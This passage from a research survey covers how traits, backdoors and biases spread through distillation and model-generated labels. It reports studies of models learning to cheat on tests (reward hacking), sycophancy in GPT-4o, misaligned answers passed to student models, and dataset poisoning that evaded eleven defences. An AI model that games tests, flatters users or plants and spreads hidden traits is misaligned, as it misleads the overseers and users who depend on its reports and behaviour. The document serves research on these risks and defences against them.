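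The traits also passed through computer code and worked solutions to simple mathematics problems, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*, a Turkish news report on the study. The traits did not pass to a student with a different base model from the teacher's. A model also didn't pick up a trait when it read the teacher's output in a prompt instead of training on it. Language models are generally good at using information in a prompt, so this suggests the output doesn't describe the trait in any form a model can read.

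### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small step of training. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher then takes a small step that gives it a trait. If the student takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs, it cannot move away from the teacher's trait and will usually move closer.

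The reasoning is short. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the teacher's parameters, and $J$ for the matrix that describes how outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. With a squared-error loss and a step size of $\eta$, the student's parameters move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

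$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, illustrates this. The model's preference for owls equals $a$, and the numbers it writes depend on $a+b$. Raising the teacher's $a$ to 0.1 therefore also shifts its numbers by 0.1. Training a student to match those numbers raises both of its parameters to 0.05, because both affect the numbers equally. The student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers. In a student with a different structure, the numbers might depend on $b-a$. Matching the same shift would then lower $a$ to −0.05, reducing the student's preference for owls.

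The theorem covers one small training step towards the teacher's full outputs. Real students train for many steps on sampled and filtered text, so experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced a similar effect with no teacher. They trained models on uniformly random numbers but left some out of the loss, based on an estimate of how each would affect the model's favourite animal. This changed which animal the models named. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that the link between a number and an animal is arbitrary and depends on the model's parameters. That would explain why a student that starts from a different model than its teacher doesn't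 acquire the trait.

### Replication on open models

OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1 is no longer available, so van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number experiment on open models in September 2026. For each trait, they drew 30,000 completions from the teacher, kept 10,000 after filtering and trained students with five random seeds. They broadly confirmed the original finding with Qwen2.5-7B and ten animals, then tried actors and politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control.

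The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B, and Ministral-8B showed almost none for any trait. Training on chess moves also passed on the traits, though generally less strongly than training on numbers. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured the elephant, dog or tiger named that animal less often than the control did. The theorem does not predict this reversal for models with the same starting point. The team suspects that differences in post-training may explain why Ministral is so resistant, but has not tested this.

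For every animal except the panda, the effect grew stronger as the team shortened the numbers from three digits to two and then one. The team had expected the opposite, because shorter numbers give the teacher fewer choices.

Training also had side effects. Only about half of the Qwen students' answers about animals were valid, compared with 99 per cent for the control. Some of the invalid answers expressed a preference in the wrong format. Qwen models also became less likely to refuse questions about politicians, which the control refused 20 to 25 per cent of the time.

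A simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's sequences from the control's. Given one of each, it scored the teacher's higher 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Small pushes that add up

Such a result does not rule out a signal that training can use. Suppose the teacher's sequences score 0.1 standard deviations higher, on average, than the control's on some hidden measure. Anyone using that measure to pick the teacher's sequence from a pair would be right only about 53 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 sequences, however, the shift adds up to 1,000 standard deviations, while the random variation adds up to only about 100, and bias in labels accumulates in the same way.

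Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, propose a mechanism of this kind. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$, they define a preference gap,

$$G(x,y) = \log P(y \mid s_{\text{trait}}, x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(y \mid s_k, x),$$

where $s_{\text{trait}}$ is the system prompt that gives the teacher its trait and $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are neutral system prompts. A positive gap means that the model is more likely to write the completion under the trait prompt. Individual gaps can be negative, but the average over the teacher's own completions is a KL divergence, so it can't be.

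The trait direction is the difference between the model's behaviour under the trait prompt and under the neutral ones. According to the proposed mechanism, each completion with a positive gap tends to push the student slightly in that direction. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the gap poorly predicted the effect of a single training example, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. The team then trained ten students, each on sequences with similar gaps. After 200 steps, the average gap in a student's data correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far the student had drifted.

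A further test comes closer to showing cause and effect. The team regularly replaced part of the training set, either at random or with the unused sequences that had the largest gaps for the student at that point. Choosing by gap led to a stronger preference than replacing at random in all six combinations of model and trait.

Given this mechanism, limiting the student's drift may also limit the transfer of traits. Liu, Dong and colleagues added a penalty to the loss whenever the student's measured drift left a narrow band around its starting point. The table shows the average percentage of student answers that named the target animal or were misaligned.

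| Student and trait | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen, dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 |
| Qwen, tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen, misaligned answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 6.4 |
| Llama, owl | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama, misaligned answers | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

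Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for the whale under ordinary fine-tuning. Llama barely acquired the other four animal preferences either, so like Ministral it is much less susceptible than Qwen.

The new penalty hardly affected Qwen's accuracy on the number task, but it lowered Llama's accuracy in the animal experiments by about 4 points. An ordinary KL penalty strong enough to suppress Qwen's misaligned answers equally well lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The new penalty works only on a trait that the developer has already identified and can measure, so it does not protect against unknown traits, which are the main worry with subliminal learning.

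The same study gives the most detailed evidence on transfer between model families. Qwen, Llama and Gemma 3 teachers each wrote 40,000 number sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 with the largest gaps by its own measure. Students named the owl 7 to 29 per cent of the time when the teacher was the same model, but never more than about 2 per cent when it came from a different family. The rate of misaligned answers reached 45 per cent for Qwen and 8 per cent for Gemma when the student trained on its own model's sequences, but stayed below 1 per cent in every pair from different families.

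Weak initial gaps don't explain the failure to transfer. In five of the six mixed pairs for the owl, the chosen sequences started with a larger average gap than the sequences from the student's own model. The drift towards the trait did not last as training continued.

### Teachers that researchers alter on purpose

Researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait in all of these experiments, apart from Long and Paulo's. The results therefore don't show how often harmful traits spread by accident. The necessary conditions are common, though. A developer who prompts a teacher to adopt a persona, then leaves the prompt out of the training data, follows much the same procedure as Cloud and colleagues. NVIDIA's specialists and the student that learned from them also had a shared origin. (A later section covers a verbal habit that spread across OpenAI's GPT-5 models.)

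A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors require much more deliberate tampering, since someone has to plant them in the teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier kinds of backdoor largely failed to reach students. However, an attacker who can anticipate the student's training data can do better.

The distillation method also affects how much of a backdoor the student picks up. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), every method passed on some of the backdoor, and on-policy distillation passed on the most. An off-policy version with the same reverse KL loss had a weaker effect, so the difference seems to come from training on the student's own text. The comparison used Llama 3.2 3B as both teacher and student, and the trigger appeared in 2 per cent of the training inputs.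 A secret trigger would rarely appear in an honest developer's data, so these experiments are mainly evidence about attacks.

### Cheating learned from correct answers

A student can also pick up a bad habit from something plainly visible in its training data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which the team counted as cheating. The team used a system prompt to tell the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time.

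The team sampled ten completions per problem and kept only honest ones, leaving 146 examples. They removed the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned the same model on them. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before, even though every answer it trained on was honest. A second model, trained on honest examples with the system prompt left in, cheated less than before.

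The reasoning before the answers may explain this result. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. One problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case for the bad test, then wrote a correct program. Training on this example reinforces the thought of cheating as well as the honest answer.

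OpenAI used the same step for a good purpose in deliberative alignment, when it removed its safety policy from the prompts. The student can adopt whatever behaviour the removed prompt encouraged, good or bad, as part of its ordinary behaviour.

Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because the examples also affected other models. GPT-4o cheated more after training on them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less, but still more than after training with the system prompt left in. The team did not train a student on the answers without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of whether the reasoning was responsible. They studied only one kind of programming task, and they think this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models of the time cheated.

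A few dishonest examples can also slip past a filter. *Countdown-Code*, a study of arithmetic puzzles in which a model can either solve the problem or tamper with the test, found that open models can learn to cheat when about 1 per cent of their distillation data contains cheating. Azarbal and colleagues removed by hand two or three dishonest solutions that their judge missed, equal to between 1 and 2 per cent of the final dataset. A judge with the same error rate might therefore leave enough cheating in the *Countdown-Code* data for models to learn it.

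### Losses that ability scores can miss

Students can also lose good traits. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, argue that distillation data may contain few examples that bear on truthfulness or ethics, so a small student may match its teacher's ability but be less trustworthy. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they don't include teacher scores and so don't measure what the students lost.

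The team used pairs of good and bad answers to make small changes to the parameters of GPT-2 and Qwen students, which ranged in size from 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The students' preference for ethical statements over unethical ones improved by 5 to 9 per cent, and their preference for true statements over false ones by 2 to 6 per cent. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, changed by less than 2 per cent. Trustworthiness can evidently change while ability stays almost the same, so developers need to measure both after distillation.

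### What filtering can remove

Filters work best on faults that are visible in a single example, such as a wrong answer, a cheating program or an explicit mention of a trait. The experiment with honest programs shows that checking only the final answer can miss problems. A developer could also reject examples with suspicious reasoning, but Azarbal and colleagues did not test how much that would help.

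Content filters do little to stop a trait that passes through numbers, because no single number expresses it. Paraphrasing text may not help either. Liu, Dong and colleagues cite work by Gisler, He and Qiu in which traits still passed between copies of the same model after paraphrasing.

Using a labeller from another model family works much better against this kind of transfer, judging by the results with number sequences. But it can make the labels less useful, as Malik and colleagues found with reward models.

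The protection is also weaker for richer data. Liu, Dong and colleagues cite a study of AI agents by Dang, Xie and Younis in which unsafe behaviour passed between model families through filtered records of the agents' actions. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned a dataset of ordinary questions and answers to make students favour a chosen person, country or religion. Llama and Qwen students trained on a Gemma teacher's text named the target as their favourite in 12 to 96 per cent of answers, while control students never did.

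Draganov and colleagues applied 11 defences to the data, and none reliably stopped the transfer. In one, a judge with a full description of the attack removed a list of party supplies that included the British term "bin liners" from the dataset meant to favour the United Kingdom. In another, a model rewrote every answer and changed "bin liners" to "trash bags", but students still acquired the preference. Answers in ordinary language may carry an attitude in many small choices of content and wording, which a student from any model family could learn from.

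Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well as its data. Their audits sometimes detected the tampering, but were less successful when the preference appeared only in response to a password.

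## Audits of bias and shared error in labellers

An audit tests a labeller directly, without training a model on its labels. Researchers show a judge or reward model texts whose origin or quality they know, then look for patterns in its judgments. This costs far less than a training run and can expose a bias before a developer uses the labeller to build a dataset.

### Preference leakage

Developers often use one model to write training data and the same model, or a related one, to evaluate the student model trained on that data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether the judge then overrates the student. They studied three relationships between the writer and the judge: the two are the same model, one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

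GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without post-training so that the students would not already reflect another model's tendencies. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students in pairs on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

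On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred the Mistral student trained on its own answers to the one trained on Gemini's 55.1 per cent of the time. Gemini preferred the GPT-4o student only 36.8 per cent of the time. Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and $\bar w_i$ the average of the two judges' figures for that student. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right).$$

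The GPT-4o student's win rate averages 45.95 per cent across the two judges, and its win rate with GPT-4o as judge is 19.9 per cent higher than that. The Gemini student averages 54.05 per cent, and its win rate with Gemini as judge is 63.2 per cent, which is 16.9 per cent higher. The score is the mean of these two relative increases, 18.4 per cent. When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is roughly the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which here is 18.3.

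| Pair of writers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that these judges are fair, because the score counts the midpoint between two judges as correct, which cancels out any preference they share. When Li and colleagues compared the judges with human annotators on 100 questions, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least. Rewording the judge's instructions also changed the scores, raising the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7 to 38.7.

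Most follow-up tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, whose average score over the two benchmarks was 23.6. One test trained new students on answers written by these students. The score was still 19.3 with the original prompts and 22.3 with different ones, so the judges' preferences persisted after a second round of distillation. When other models from each family did the judging, the score fell to 8.9 for closely related versions (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to 2.8 for older ones.

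The kind of label mattered too. In one test, SFT used human-written data, and GPT-4o and Gemini then chose between pairs for DPO but wrote no completions. The score was 5.2. A preference pair passes on much less of the labeller's style than a completion does, which may explain the difference.

Leakage is a problem for any developer that uses a single model family to generate data, filter it and evaluate the resulting model. A developer that used GPT-4o throughout would report that its Mistral student beat the Gemini student by 55 to 45. With Gemini as the judge, the same student loses by 37 to 63. Filtering would probably widen the gap by keeping the completions that the judge scores highest, although the experiment did not include a filter. The developer could keep reporting gains that would not appear under a judge from another model family.

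### Detecting and correcting leakage

Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a judge is related to a student's teacher. When the team mixed a teacher's answers with human-written text or other models' answers, the leakage score rose with the teacher's share of the data, and there was no clear threshold below which the share was safe.

The judges also did no better than guessing when asked whether one of their own students had written an answer, and were right 30 to 53 per cent of the time. But a small classifier told the three writers' students apart with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The students' answers evidently carry traces of the teacher, and a judge can respond to those traces without being able to identify their source.

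Some of the traces a teacher model leaves in its student are grammatical. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on text from five open models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Neither comparing wording nor measuring how well each candidate teacher predicted the student's text helped much. Common sequences of four parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and two nouns, worked better. A simple classifier using these patterns identified the right teacher 51 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The method requires the true teacher to be among the candidates, and further training or a mixture of teachers could weaken these patterns, so a match is weak evidence that a company copied a particular model.

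To find out what the judges were responding to, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while preserving their meaning. With a newer Gemini model as one of the judges, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 when the rewriting removed stylistic features and to 9.8 when it removed formatting. The score for Llama and Gemini fell less, from 18.8 to about 14.5 with either change. Style and formatting therefore account for part of the leakage, but much of it remains after rewriting.

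The team also tested corrections on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student related to GPT-4. Before correction, GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly rejected it. This gap was 18.3 points when GPT-4 was told to be impartial, 18.7 with paraphrasing, and 15.6 when it reasoned before giving its verdict. Estimating the bias from similar held-out examples and subtracting it reduced the gap to 7.3 points. This was the only correction that worked well, and it requires reliable labels for the held-out examples.

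### Self-preference and real quality

Research on preference leakage grew out of earlier work on self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own answers. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) reported that judges could recognise their own news summaries and that this ability correlated with preferring them. Such a preference is hard to interpret, because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by subtracting a gold-standard quality score from the score a judge gives its own answers.

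Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. Such a judge will often choose its own wrong answer, but it might choose another model's wrong answer just as often.

They therefore repeated each such comparison, replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62 per cent chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent, so only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured effect, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

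In a repeat of the news summary experiment, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than it did other models' inferior summaries. But GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and the samples were small. Self-preference persisted elsewhere, especially in the larger Qwen models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections much higher than those of other models, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections much higher.

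The same confusion affects measurements of bias towards a model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four, though never their own. The obvious measure of bias is how much more support a judge gives to models from its own family than to other models. By this measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16.0 points and the Yi judge had none, but Qwen's answers were also the best in the set and Yi's were the worst.

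The team instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0 per cent support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4 per cent from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers received 49.7 and 42.1 per cent, also a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, giving an average bias of 6.7 points across the four models. The bias did not shrink when the team controlled for human judgements of quality, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

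Familiarity may explain much of this family bias. Judges gave a typical token a probability of about 0.50 in text from related models, compared with 0.25 in text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 per cent, though that doesn't prove familiarity causes the bias. Position bias was a bigger problem for these judges, as swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of comparisons. Averaging over both orders, as Google did in its comparison of human and model labels, cancels position bias but leaves many pairs as uninformative ties.

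### Errors that models share

An unrelated judge avoids self-preference, but it can still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

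Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Kim and colleagues then used a judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. The judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had failed. A developer who used such a judge to select training data would discard correct answers that could help a student do better than the judge.

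Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy, the similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

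Two independent models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions should both be right 64 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of the questions, $\kappa$ is $(0.80-0.653)/(1-0.653)$, or about 0.42. (The full measure uses each model's probabilities for all the options instead of only its chosen answer.)

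Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation reflects the ability of the models being marked, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

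Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and again the stronger models' mistakes were more alike. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Errors in the answer keys could contribute, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and it would be counted as a shared mistake. Both studies used multiple-choice tests, so they are weaker evidence about essays or advice.

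### Three judges, or one judge three times

A developer might hope to outvote individual errors with a panel. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict 20 per cent of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or when all three do:

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104.$$

Suppose three judges label by majority vote and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time if the judges err independently, and 20 per cent if they always err together. If they are all right or all wrong together on half of the items and err independently on the other half, the majority is wrong $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.104$, or 15.2 per cent of the time, which halves the panel's advantage over a single judge.

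| Errors | Majority of three wrong | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Shared half the time | 15.2% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Always shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Shared errors weaken a unanimity filter more than a majority vote. Keeping only unanimous labels works very well when judges err independently, but when their errors are partly shared, the error rate among the kept labels is about nine times as high. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because the shared errors alone make the majority wrong at least 10 per cent of the time.

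Real panels are in roughly this position. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, while in the half-shared example it is 0.5. For $k$ judges with an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is about

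$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

which gives 2.18 for this panel. It can never exceed 2.6 at that correlation, however many judges the developer adds.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8 per cent) and well below the 94 per cent or so predicted for independent judges. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11 per cent of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. The test deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. However, a test on preference pairs also gave about two effective votes.

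Panels can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, combined 21 judge configurations and got the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual member. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A developer with money for one more judge is therefore better off adding a model from a new family than the same model with a new prompt.

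### What reward models inherit

A scalar reward model can keep the value biases of its underlying language model after training on preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) audited ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever.

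Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. One developer trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest. The original language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before post-training.

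To test whether more preference data would correct the bias, the team trained small reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed as the data grew, and offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs. At that size, a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. A gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in another group's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that group's training method preserves more of the original language model.

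Evidence on length and flattery is less complete. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length-related bias in three of four judges, all but Skywork, so a developer can't assume that every judge has it. Christian and colleagues cite work by Bharadwaj and colleagues on flattery and padding as an example of how reward models can pass unintended biases to policies.

### From a biased score to a trained model

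A bias in a labeller doesn't necessarily survive training. Google's small labeller had a strong position bias, yet its labels still trained a good policy. A reward model's taste for "Freedom" may hardly matter to a policy that mostly writes code. Training can also make a small bias much worse, as when policies learn to mislead their judges. An audit of fixed texts cannot show which of these will happen. (The next section covers a biased reward in a production system.)

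Goel and colleagues directly link an audit measure to the result of training, which is rare. They fine-tuned larger student models on labels from smaller models, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. On average, the students started at 75.1 per cent accuracy and gained 7.4 points, ending 3.3 points above the models that had labelled their data. Students gained more on tasks where their errors were less like the labeller's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This fits the condition Geng and colleagues derived for learning from a weak teacher, that its errors must be largely unrelated to the student's. But Goel and colleagues observed differences in similarity rather than manipulating them, so their results don't establish that choosing a less similar labeller would have caused the larger gains.

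## Case reports from deployed systems

An audit can reveal a labeller's bias before training begins, but developers sometimes discover one only after releasing the trained model. Their reports can show that a failure happens in production, at full scale and despite the company's usual tests, but not how often it happens, because companies mainly investigate problems that someone notices and publish only some of what they find.

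OpenAI has published detailed post-mortems of two such failures. Many reports also describe developers training on a competitor's model without permission, but most of the evidence comes from the companies making the accusations.

### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's answers asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company was not especially alarmed. A few months later, the increase was even bigger under GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked it to an optional personality called Nerdy.

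ChatGPT's Nerdy personality used a system prompt asking for an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained part of the difference, since a model told to be playful will tend to use playful words. But mentions also seemed to increase from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

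OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare completions that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, OpenAI's reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for completions with either word. If the words had no effect on the reward, one would expect about 50 per cent. OpenAI does not report how many datasets it examined or how much higher the scores were.

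Comparing completions for the same task controls for differences between tasks, but a completion that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the higher reward might have been for the playfulness rather than the word. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same completions and rescoring them, but it doesn't report doing so. In either case, completions with goblins received higher rewards, and training made them more common.

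OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to responses without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute increase without the prompt would have been much harder to spot, because a doubling from 0.06 to 0.12 per cent of responses is far less obvious to users than a doubling from 5 to 10 per cent.

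OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded completions contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the model's rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses some of those rollouts as SFT data.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

The fourth step matters most for later models, because saved completions can be used to train even a model that never receives the reward. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The loop resembles mathematical models of repeated selection, in which a mild preference grows stronger with each round. Unlike a preference for owls hidden in number sequences, this habit could be found by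 searching for the right word.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the mentions immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress them.

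In GPT-5.5, the habit outlasted the personality that had encouraged it, but exactly how is unclear. The SFT data is one likely route. The old reward may also have been active during some of GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning, but OpenAI does not say. Retraining the model without the affected SFT examples would distinguish between the two explanations, but it would be very expensive.

OpenAI also doesn't say what produced the Nerdy reward. A program can't easily measure playfulness, so the scorer was probably a reward model or a judge. If so, the first half of the loop is an example from a deployed system of a policy amplifying a labeller's unintended preference. The second half uses model-generated labels whatever the scorer was, because the model wrote the completions that became SFT data.

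This habit was fairly easy to trace because "goblin" is a rare word and simple to count. Overconfident claims could spread through the same five steps if a reward slightly favoured them, but they would be harder to trace because they share no distinctive word to search for.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the effect, then began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

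In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains these updates with supervised fine-tuning on completions written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with several rewards, which cover things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

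A weighted average shows how this can happen without any fault in the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward based on user ratings scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the primary reward has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer leads by $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ points. If the weight is split equally, the flattering answer leads by $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$ points. The two answers tie when the primary reward has 60 per cent of the weight, so near that point a small adjustment can reverse which answer the policy learns to prefer. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

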